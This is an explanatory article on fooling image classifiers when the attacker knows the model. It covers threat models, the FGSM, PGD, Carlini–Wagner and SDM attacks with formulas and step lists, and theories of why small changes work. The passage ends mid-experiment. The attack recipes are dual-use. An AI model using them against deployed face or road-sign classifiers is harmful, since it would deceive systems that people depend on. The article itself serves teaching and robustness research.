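# Fooling image classifiers when the model is known

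## What is an image classifier, and what can an attacker know about it?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "ship". The label with the highest score is its answer. Classifiers read road signs for driving systems and check faces against identity documents. Researchers have known since 2013 that a person who can inspect a classifier can calculate a change to a picture that makes the answer wrong. The change is often too small for anyone to notice. They call the changed picture an adversarial example. How hard the calculation is depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the classifier.

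### From pixels to a label

To a computer a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 3,072. The simplest classifier in Stanford CS231n (2025), the university's course on computer vision, turns those 3,072 numbers into ten scores with one formula:

$$f(x, W) = Wx + b$$

Here $x$ is the list of pixel values, $W$ is a table of weights with one row of 3,072 numbers for each of the ten labels, and $b$ is a list of ten numbers called biases.

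Lecture slides by Dhruv Batra give a toy example with three labels and a picture of four pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The "cat" weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the "cat" bias is 1.1, so the cat score is 0.2×56 − 0.5×231 + 0.1×24 + 2.0×2 + 1.1, or −96.8. The same calculation with the weights and biases for the other two labels gives 437.9 for "dog" and 60.75 for "ship", so the classifier picks "dog", the label with the highest score. The deep neural networks used in practice stack many layers of such sums, with simple non-linear functions in between, and can have millions or billions of weights. The architecture (the plan of the layers) and the weights still determine the scores for any picture.

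To train a classifier, developers start with random weights, run it on pictures that people have already labelled, and measure how bad its scores are with a loss function, which the University of Washington's *Lecture 3* describes as a measure of "our unhappiness with the scores". A common loss function converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right label. The loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01.

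Training then needs to know which way to move each weight, and the gradient supplies that. It is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a short step against its slope,

$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha \, \nabla_W \, \text{loss},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, and repeats this over a great many pictures until the loss is low.

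The same calculation yields a second gradient, which training of this ordinary kind has no use for at the pixels. For a layer that computes $Y = XW$, with pictures as the rows of $X$, the teaching notes of Stanford CS231n give both:

$$\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial W} = X^\top \frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial Y}, \qquad \frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial X} = \frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial Y} W^\top$$

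A developer uses the left-hand formula to change the weights so that the loss falls. The right-hand formula contains $W$, and anyone who knows $W$ can use it to calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel. An attacker wants the loss to rise and can alter the picture but not the weights, so the right-hand formula is the useful one for an attack.

### What counts as an adversarial example

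Write $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the change. An adversarial example is a picture

$$x' = x + \delta \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \ne y,$$

where $f$ now stands for the label that the classifier picks. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the rules allow the attacker. Most researchers also require that the classifier was right about $x$ to begin with.

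The double bars stand for a norm, a way of putting one size on a whole list of changes. The choice of norm matters more than it may seem. Take the four-pixel picture again and alter it in three ways:

| Change to the four pixels | L0: how many pixels change | L2: straight-line length | L∞: largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| +6, −8, 0, 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| +5, −5, +5, +5 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

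The L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares) is the same for all of them. An L∞ budget of 5 permits only the faint change spread over every pixel, while an L0 budget of 1 permits only the change to a single pixel. These differences are much larger in real pictures. Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image by 8 levels out of 255 gives an L2 length of about 443. Changing one number from 0 to 255 gives a length of only 255, though the resulting dot may be far easier to spot. A budget can therefore be interpreted only if its norm and scale are stated.

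Norm budgets stand in for the condition that matters, which is that a person would still label the picture correctly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, concede that these budgets are "highly limited" as a description of real threats. An attacker with a printer has no reason to keep each pixel within 8 levels of its original value. The guide defends the budgets because they make claims testable, and because a classifier that fails under a tiny change will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules. But passing the norm test is no evidence that a classifier is safe against a sticker.

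Attackers also have different goals. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $t$ in advance and needs $f(x') = t$. (*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, uses the terms "error-generic" and "error-specific".) An untargeted attack is enough for someone who wants a camera to miss a stop sign, but someone who wants to pass as a particular employee needs a targeted one. When there are only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

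Carlini and colleagues set out two ways to measure how well a classifier stands up to all this. An evaluator can fix the budget and look for the highest loss within it, averaged over test pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f(x'), y\big) \Big]$$

Alternatively, the evaluator can look for the smallest change that causes an error. Evaluators usually can't compute exact answers, so they run the best attacks they have, and a better attack may later lower the measured robustness. Random testing can't replace these attacks because it can easily miss rare failures that an attacker would search for deliberately. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

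### The two papers of 2013

People had fooled learned classifiers before 2013. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the history back to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on simple spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently introduced a general method that treats fooling a classifier as an optimisation problem and uses the gradient to solve it.

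In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) studied the version with a fixed budget, a maximum distance between the altered input and the original. Their classifiers labeled inputs as legitimate or malicious using a score $g(x)$ that was positive for malicious inputs. The attack pushed $g$ as low as possible within that distance. They wanted a confident error because a defender can catch an input that has barely crossed the threshold by shifting the threshold slightly.

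The researchers demonstrated the attack on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, using a linear support vector machine, an older type of classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. With the total change in grey level capped at 5,000, about 2.5% of the possible maximum, the classifier took a "3" for a "7", although the altered image hardly looked like a 7. They ran a more serious test on malware hidden in PDF files, where the classifier counted keywords and the attacker could only add them. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get nearly every malicious file past the linear classifier. Neural networks held up better because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which gave the attack little slope to follow. When the researchers added a term to the attack that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, it worked against the networks much more often.

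Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that produced a label of their choosing while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found one for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects in photographs, labelled every photograph in one altered set "ostrich", after changes that averaged less than two levels in 255.

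The same paper also compares calculated changes with random noise on handwritten digits. Calculated changes with a typical size of about 0.06, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still got 51% of them right. The network is vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which random noise almost never matches. Szegedy and colleagues also found that some of their examples fooled networks they had not attacked.

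### What the attacker may know

Both groups let the attacker look inside the model. How much that assumption carries depends on the alternatives, and the 2025 NIST taxonomy is the usual reference for naming them. It files adversarial examples under "evasion": attacks on a finished model that alter its inputs, as opposed to "poisoning", which tampers with training. It then sorts attackers by knowledge into white-box (full), black-box (little or none) and grey-box (anything between). The steps in practice are finer than three words suggest:

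| What the attacker has | What it allows | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights, training data and defences | Exact gradients, and an attack fitted to the defence | White-box |
| Architecture and weights, but no training data | Exact gradients | Grey-box |
| Architecture, but no weights | Training a similar model to attack instead | Grey-box |
| Data resembling the training data | Training a stand-in, perhaps a cruder one | Grey-box |
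| Queries that return scores | Estimating the gradient from how the scores move | Black-box, score-based |
| Queries that return only a label | Searching for the point where the label flips | Black-box, decision-based |
| No access at all | Attacking some other model and hoping the result carries over | Black-box |

The distinction between the top two rows matters less than their names imply. Under NIST's general definition, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a model's weights counts as grey-box. But the gradient with respect to the picture depends on the weights and the picture, not on the training photographs. In the NIST report's pages on evasion, Vassilev and colleagues require knowledge of only the architecture and parameters, which is how most of the literature uses "white-box".

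An attacker may also know the classifier's preprocessing and its defences. Preprocessing is the resizing and rescaling of a picture before the classifier receives it. The PDF study listed the equivalent step, which turns a real object into numbers, among the things an attacker may or may not know. NIST's white-box attacker knows which defences are in place and designs an attack to get around them, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

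### Why defenders assume the worst

Few real attackers have everything in the top row, but researchers test against one who does, a practice they take from cryptography. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it "without causing trouble" (as translated in Petitcolas (2023), *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system." Only the key needs to stay secret, and the third rule requires that it be easy to change.

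A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything about the classifier also holds against one who knows less, but a defence tested only against an uninformed attacker may fail against an informed one. Attackers can learn a classifier's design through leaks or from former employees. Assuming full knowledge is deliberately pessimistic, so a white-box result describes the worst case and doesn't give the odds that a given attacker will succeed. An attack can fail even with full access, according to *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks* in the HEART library's software documentation.

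The analogy with ciphers is also loose. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret that is easy to replace and that nobody can work out by querying the system. A model's weights make a poor key by that standard. Replacing them means training again, and the 2013 results on other networks suggest that the new model would share some of the old one's faults. A fixed random vector added to every output also fails, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

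If a classifier draws new random numbers for each picture, an attacker may know the weights, the code and the distribution of the random numbers, but still not know the next draw. Several defences rely on this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list the resulting shifts in the gradients as one way a defence can look stronger than it is. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that deterministic versions of the defences it covers were just as robust, and that the randomness helped attackers who could try repeatedly. If an altered picture fools the classifier on one draw in ten, and the draws are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty submissions.

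## How do a model's weights show an attacker what to change?

Software calculates the gradients from the previous section by backpropagation. A forward pass carries the picture through the layers to the scores and stores each layer's output. A backward pass then works from the loss towards the input one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's weights. An attacker needs only one more multiplication than training does to get the slope of the loss for every pixel.

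### The gradient at the pixels

Take a small network with one hidden layer. It computes $h = \max(0, W_1 x)$, then the scores $s = W_2 h$ (leaving out the biases), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p$. With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient at the pixels is

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = W_1^\top D \, W_2^\top (p - e_y)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The list $e_y$ has a 1 for the right label and 0 elsewhere, so $p - e_y$ is the error in the probabilities. Multiplying by $W_2^\top$ carries that error back to the hidden layer. $D$ is a table of ones and zeros that removes the hidden units that were zero for this picture, and $W_1^\top$ carries the rest to the pixels. An attacker with the weights can calculate every factor, while one without them has at best $p$, and only if the system reports probabilities. Deeper networks add more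 factors of the same kind.

Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018), in their lecture slides *Adversarial Examples*, describe the attack as gradient descent on the change to the picture. The attack needs no special software. The tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM*, from the popular machine-learning library TensorFlow, teaches the calculation to ordinary programmers.

### What knowing the weights is worth

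The simplest case is a single score that is a weighted sum of the pixels, $s = w \cdot x$. Adding $\delta$ to the picture moves the score by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the picture shows. If no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, the best the attacker can do is to push each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w), \qquad w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, (|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

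In the four-pixel picture of the previous section, the "cat" weights were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The change +5, −5, +5, +5 matches their signs and raises the cat score by 5 × 2.8, or 14. No other change of at most 5 per pixel raises it more. But 14 is tiny next to the 534.7 points by which "dog" led "cat", because the attacker has only four pixels to change.

Photographs have far more. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 numbers. Scale them to run from 0 to 1, suppose every weight has size 0.01, and allow a budget of 8/255. The aligned change moves the score by

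$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 47$$

Now suppose the attacker doesn't know the weights and picks each sign by tossing a coin. Each pixel still moves by the full 8/255, so the picture looks about equally altered, but most of the pushes cancel. The average effect is zero and the typical size of the effect (its standard deviation) is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.12$$

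In this example, a change chosen using the weights has about 388 times the effect of noise of the same size. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs. Noise would have to be 388 times larger to have the same effect, which would mean moving each pixel by about 12 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

Real weights vary in size, which lowers the ratio somewhat, to about 310 if they follow a bell curve centred on zero. The attacker also doesn't need to get every sign right. With 60% of them right, the score still moves by about 9.4, nearly 80 times the effect of noise. This tolerance matters for deep networks, where the gradient is only a rough guide.

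The same arithmetic gives the budget needed to flip an answer. For a classifier that picks one of two labels by the sign of $w \cdot x$, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the sign-aligned change that exactly reverses the score:

$$x' = x - 2\,|w \cdot x| \, \frac{\text{sign}(w \cdot x) \, \text{sign}(w)}{\|w\|_1}$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, 1,505 in the example. A score of +10 becomes −10 if every pixel moves by 20/1,505, about 3.4 levels out of 255, and reaches zero if every pixel moves half as far.

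### One step: the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) applied this recipe to deep networks. Near the original picture, it treated the loss as a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient in place of $w$. The resulting fast gradient sign method (FGSM) has three steps.

1. Run the picture forward and compute the loss for its correct label.
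2. Run backward to get the gradient at the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip any value that leaves the valid range.

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, y)\big)$$

The researchers demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, with a picture of a panda. The network gave "panda" a probability of 57.7%. After a change of 0.007 per pixel, equal to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the network's scale, it classified the image as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Given the pattern of gradient signs alone, the network labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence. So the pattern produced "gibbon" only in combination with the panda, because its signs came from the gradient at that photograph.

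FGSM was designed to be fast. It needs only one forward and one backward pass for each picture, whereas the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues had to solve an optimisation problem. For a linear classifier with two labels, no other change within the same budget does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to separate handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. That budget would be very large for a photograph, but these digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them after the change.

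### Where the straight line bends

The table $D$ in the gradient formula is one reason a deep network is not a linear function of its pixels. When a pixel changes enough to switch a hidden unit on or off, an entry in $D$ changes, and so does the gradient. A network made of such units divides the space of possible images into regions, each with its own linear formula.

An invented example with two pixels shows how one step can then fail. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the pixels as fractions of the budget, so both must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the right label leads its nearest rival by

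$$\text{lead}(a, b) = 0.85 - a - 0.2\,b + 0.5 \max(0, \; a + b - 0.6)$$

The attack succeeds when the lead falls below zero. At the original picture the last term is switched off, and the gradient recommends raising both pixels. FGSM therefore jumps to $a = 1$, $b = 1$. On the way the last term switches on, and the lead ends at +0.35, so the attack fails. An attacker who moves a quarter of the budget at a time and recalculates the gradient after each move does better:

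| Move | $a$ | $b$ | Lead of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.025 |

After the second move the gradient at $b$ has changed sign, and the attacker turns round on that pixel.

Evidence is mixed on how much real networks bend over the distance of an attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear regions along straight lines from an image and found that the image and its FGSM version lie in different ones. The line in the FGSM direction also crossed more regions than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the straight-line account. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the target label's score from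 1,000 original test images to their adversarial versions and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can hold because the score can stay nearly straight across many region boundaries if its slope changes only a little at each one, and counting regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes.

How much the curvature of the loss matters seems to depend on the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that for small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM's result is close to that of a longer search. As the budget grows, successful changes resemble the original gradient less and less. Some point partly against it, as $b$ does at the end of the example.

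### Repeated steps: projected gradient descent

The stepwise attack is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, although the attacker raises the loss instead of lowering it. Earlier researchers had already repeated FGSM in small steps. Mądry and colleagues made random starting points part of the attack and studied what it finds.

1. Pick a random starting picture $x^0$ within the budget around $x$.
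2. Compute the gradient at the current picture $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and to the valid range. This is the "projection", written $\Pi$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then start again from other random points if the attack has failed.

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x^t, y))\big)$$

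On small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 8 levels, and took 7 or 20 steps of 2 levels each. Seven steps add up to 14 levels, which is enough for a pixel to reach the limit from its original value and still turn back where the gradient changes.

Gradient ascent can get stuck on a minor peak, and a deep network's loss has many peaks. To test how much this weakens an attack, researchers started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss won't find much higher peaks than PGD does. Their evidence covers only the images they tried, and they acknowledge that there may be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find.

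*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (November 2026) still treats PGD as the standard reference attack for L∞ budgets, and FGSM as the minimum that any robust model must withstand. PGD's extra steps take an attacker little time. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a newer attack, reports that one PGD step on 128 photographs took about 0.38 seconds with a large image network on a single graphics card. At that rate, a hundred steps take roughly 0.3 seconds per photograph.

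### The Carlini–Wagner attack: the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change and look for the highest loss within that limit. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$, as Szegedy and colleagues had in 2013. Reaching the chosen label is hard to optimise for directly, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no useful slope. Szegedy and colleagues had replaced this requirement with a penalty, the classifier's ordinary loss on the target label. They minimised the size of the change plus this penalty, and searched for the right balance between the two. Carlini and Wagner kept this approach but used a different penalty.

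Their penalty compares raw scores, called logits, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Write $Z_i(x')$ for the logit of label $i$. The margin loss is

$$\text{margin}(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\Big)$$

If the best rival has a logit of 12 and the target has 9, the margin loss is 3. It reaches zero when the target draws level. The number $\kappa$ sets how far past that point the attack should push: with $\kappa = 0$ the penalty stops once the target is level, and a larger value produces a more confident mistake. The attacker then minimises

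$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{margin}(x + \delta)$$

where $c$ sets the weight of fooling the classifier against keeping the change small.

The margin loss uses logits because the ordinary loss has almost no slope when the model is very confident in the right label. Suppose that label leads all the others by 14 points. Softmax gives it a probability within about a millionth of 1, and the slope of the ordinary loss at its score is also about a millionth, while the slope of the margin loss is still 1. Carlini and Wagner found that, for the objective built on the ordinary loss, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial one. No single $c$ suits both places, because a value large enough to start the search will later drive it forward regardless of how much the image changes. FGSM and PGD suffer less from this because they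 keep only the sign of each slope.

The researchers compared seven penalties on handwritten digits. One was identical to the margin loss except that it used probabilities instead of logits. When the attack had to reach the most difficult target label for each image, it succeeded 18% of the time with probabilities and every time with logits.

The full attack has some further machinery.

1. Replace the pixels with new variables $u$ through $x' = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh(u) + 1)$. Whatever value $u$ takes, the pixel stays between 0 and 1, so the search never has to clip anything.
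2. For a given $c$, run an optimiser called Adam on $u$. In the comparison of penalties this meant 10,000 steps.
3. If the attack succeeded, try a smaller $c$, and if it failed, a larger one. Twenty rounds of this halving search find a $c$ that is barely large enough.
4. Round every pixel to a whole level. If the rounding undoes the attack, adjust single pixel values until it works again.

The last step matters because the changes are often so small that rounding could destroy them. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner changed the output of Inception v3, a photograph classifier with 1,000 labels, by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel.

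The attack also has versions for other norms. Vakanski (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models* that the L∞ version needed a new penalty because the plain L∞ norm penalises only the largest change. This version instead penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold. The L0 version repeatedly discards the pixels that contribute least until the attack stops working, which leaves a small set of pixels to alter.

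Other attacks use the derivatives differently. DeepFool treats the network as linear, calculates the shortest route to a boundary between labels, moves the image towards it and recalculates. An attack by Papernot and colleagues ranks pixels by how strongly they favour the target label and changes the top pair at each step. According to Vakanski, it succeeded on 97% of attempts on handwritten digits while altering about 4% of the pixels. Some attacks shift pixels sideways instead of changing their brightness. An attacker chooses among these methods based on the budget, but all of them need derivatives that come from the weights.

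### Aiming at a chosen label

Turning FGSM or PGD into a targeted attack takes two edits. The attacker computes the loss for the target label $t$ instead of the correct one, and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss on $t$ falls:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(x, t)\big)$$

In a linear classifier with one row of weights per label, the attacker shifts each pixel in the direction given by the sign of the matching entry in $w_t - w_y$, the target label's row minus the correct label's row. This raises the target's score relative to the correct label's, and the other labels' rows don't affect the choice of direction.

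Making a classifier give a chosen wrong label usually takes a larger change to the image than causing any wrong label. On handwritten digits, the Carlini–Wagner attack with the best penalty needed an average L2 change of 1.94 to reach the easiest wrong label for each image, 3.47 for a label picked at random, and 6.03 for the hardest. The hardest label took about three times as large a change as the easiest, but with access to the weights, the attack succeeded every time in all three cases.

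Targeted attacks are also useful to an attacker who doesn't care which wrong label the classifier gives. Running one towards each of several wrong labels and keeping the best result often works better than a single untargeted attack, which may move the image towards a label it can't reach within the budget.

### Success rates on undefended classifiers

The results below are for undefended classifiers under L∞ budgets. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) reports the figures for ResNet-50, a widely used network for classifying photographs. CLIP is a model trained on captioned pictures. Liu and colleagues attacked a version that had no robust training, using images from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

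| Classifier | Budget (pixels from 0 to 1) | Right with no attack | Right under FGSM | Right under PGD | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, "maxout" network | 0.25 | 99% | 10.6% | not given | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.3 | 99.2% | 6.4% | not given | Mądry and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 81.5% | 17.1% | 2.0% | *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation* |
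| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 8/255 (0.031) | 51.2% | not given | 2.5% | Liu and colleagues |

The rows are hard to compare because the budgets differ so much. The ResNet-50 paper describes its perturbations as minimal, but 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the usual budget for photographs. Comparing one step (FGSM) with ten is still fair because both attacks had the same budget, and the ten-step attack removed most of the correct answers that FGSM had left.

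The CLIP row has the most realistic budget, but its success rate includes photographs the model got wrong without an attack. Liu and colleagues report a rate of 97.55% for PGD, but the model had already misclassified 48.76% of the photographs before the attack. PGD made it misclassify about 95% of the rest. Carlini and Wagner, who set no budget and looked for the smallest change, reached their chosen label on every image in all three of their test collections, including ImageNet.

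When an attack can change an image by any amount, a 100% success rate is easy to reach, so the size of the change is a better measure of the attack. Mądry and colleagues point out that anyone allowed to change pixels by half their range can turn every photograph uniform grey.

### Stronger attacks since then

Undefended classifiers already fail so often that newer attacks can hardly raise the failure rate. Researchers designing these attacks mostly aim to find smaller changes, use less computation, or break classifiers that developers have trained to resist attacks.

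*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the model per image. It scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest change that any attack found, with 100% for always matching the best. On small colour photographs with an L∞ budget, averaged over one undefended network and four defended ones, FGSM scored 62.9%. The best attack scored 97.6%. It was a targeted form of APGD, a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all of the high-ranking ones rescaled the gradient so that its raw size didn't set the length of the step.

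The Carlini–Wagner attack scored 62.5%, among the worst results in the L∞ ranking. This largely reflects the limit on computation, because the attack normally runs for far longer than 2,000 passes allow. The results were more favorable to its margin loss. On ImageNet, the original code for APGD scored 39.1%, while a version from another software library scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used the ordinary loss and the library used a loss based on differences between logits. They didn't isolate the cause, but Carlini and Wagner would have predicted this gap.

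Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) starts from a related fault in PGD. Liu and colleagues noticed that a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. In one example, PGD reduced the right label's probability to 30.25%, but the classifier still chose it because the rest was spread over nine other labels, none above 20.24%. Another attack on the same image left the right label with 34.74% but fooled the classifier by raising a single rival to 57.45%. The ordinary loss depends only on the right label's probability, so it was higher for the failed attack (1.196) than for the successful one (1.057).

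This limits what we can conclude from the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. PGD may well get close to the highest loss that gradients can reach and still miss an input that the model misclassifies at a lower loss.

SDM therefore changes its objective as it goes. In the first stage it pushes down the probability of the right label, much as PGD does. Later stages try to gather the freed probability on one rival. Write $P_y$ for the probability of the right label, $P_\tau$ for that of the strongest wrong label and $P_n$ for the $n$-th largest probability overall. While the attack is still failing, stage $n$ raises a quantity that is essentially

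$$\frac{P_\tau - P_y}{P_\tau - P_n}$$

The numerator is negative until the attack succeeds. The ratio rises towards zero when the most likely wrong label catches up with the correct one, and also when label $n$ loses probability. Each stage starts where the previous one finished, and the whole cycle can repeat. Each update works as in PGD, taking a small step along the sign of the gradient and then clipping the result.

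On six classifiers trained to resist attack, Liu and colleagues found that PGD missed between 1.5% and 3% of images in this way, and SDM succeeded on at least nine in ten of those. On the undefended CLIP model, success rose from 97.55% with PGD to 99.25% with SDM, again counting pictures the model already had wrong. The gap widens to several percentage points on some defended models, and each SDM step takes about as long as a PGD step. SDM saves the most time compared with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that researchers use to test defences. On one large defended network, SDM succeeded on 70.31% of images in 3.12 hours, while AutoAttack succeeded on 70.52% in 111.92 hours. The researchers acknowledge that they divided the attack into cycles and stages by trial and error, and a new type of network may need fresh tuning. SDM's advantage disappears when larger pixel changes are allowed. At a limit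 of 24/255, APGD fooled one defended network on 99.60% of images and SDM on 99.46%.

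## Why do such small changes alter the answer?

The methods of the previous section can make a network mislabel almost any photograph by changing each pixel by a few levels. This works even on networks that label new photographs very well. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Most of these are compatible, so the dispute is largely about how much each one explains.

### Networks that are too linear

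Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an attacker's tiny changes alter the answer because deep networks contain parts that behave almost linearly, so the changes add up as they do in a weighted sum. Designers use such parts because they make networks easier to train. Earlier accounts had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity or their tendency to memorise training pictures.

Some of their best evidence comes from a radial basis function (RBF) network, which behaves differently. It scores a picture by its distance from a stored centre, so its confidence fades in every direction away from that centre. On handwritten digits altered with FGSM, a shallow RBF network got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. The maxout network in the previous section's table is built from nearly linear parts, and its average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. However, RBF networks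 generalise poorly, and the researchers couldn't get deeper versions to fit even the training data.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in a modern network. Replacing only the final linear layer with one that measures distance to a centre for each label made an ordinarily trained network much harder to fool with very small changes, but worse at telling similar classes apart. Wang attributes only part of the network's weakness to its original linear layer.

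The main objection, made by Tanay and Griffin in 2016, is that adding pixels increases the score from what the picture actually shows along with the attacker's contribution. A linear classifier becomes fragile only if much of its weight lies along directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. Linearity explains how an attacker exploits such weights, but it doesn't explain why training would produce them.

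### Too little training data

One possible reason is that there are too few training pictures to learn better weights. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) analyses this using two artificial classes that form clouds around opposite points in $n$ dimensions. In the case studied, one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also withstands changes within a fixed L∞ limit requires a number of examples that grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$, whatever the training method. The value of $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55 for a colour image 32 pixels square and 388 for one 224 pixels square.

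The explanation is similar to the coin-tossing arithmetic in the previous section. Weights learned from one example contain the true direction plus noise. The noise mostly cancels out on a new picture, but an attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel along the noise as well as the true direction.

The result depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also studied pictures whose pixels take only two values, and there a step that rounds each pixel back to the nearer value removes the need for extra examples. Handwritten digits, unlike photographs, are close to that case. The theorem also concerns training that aims at robustness. It gives no reason to expect that ordinary training would produce a robust classifier with unlimited data, because a pattern can be fragile and still predict the label.

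### Features that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two labels, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the budget allows:

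$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it doesn't favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well. On this account, the attacker's change adds real evidence for the wrong label, which people don't use.

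The researchers tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

1. They trained an ordinary network, which got 95.3% of unseen photographs right.
2. For each training photograph they picked a target label, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent every member of one category to the same other category.
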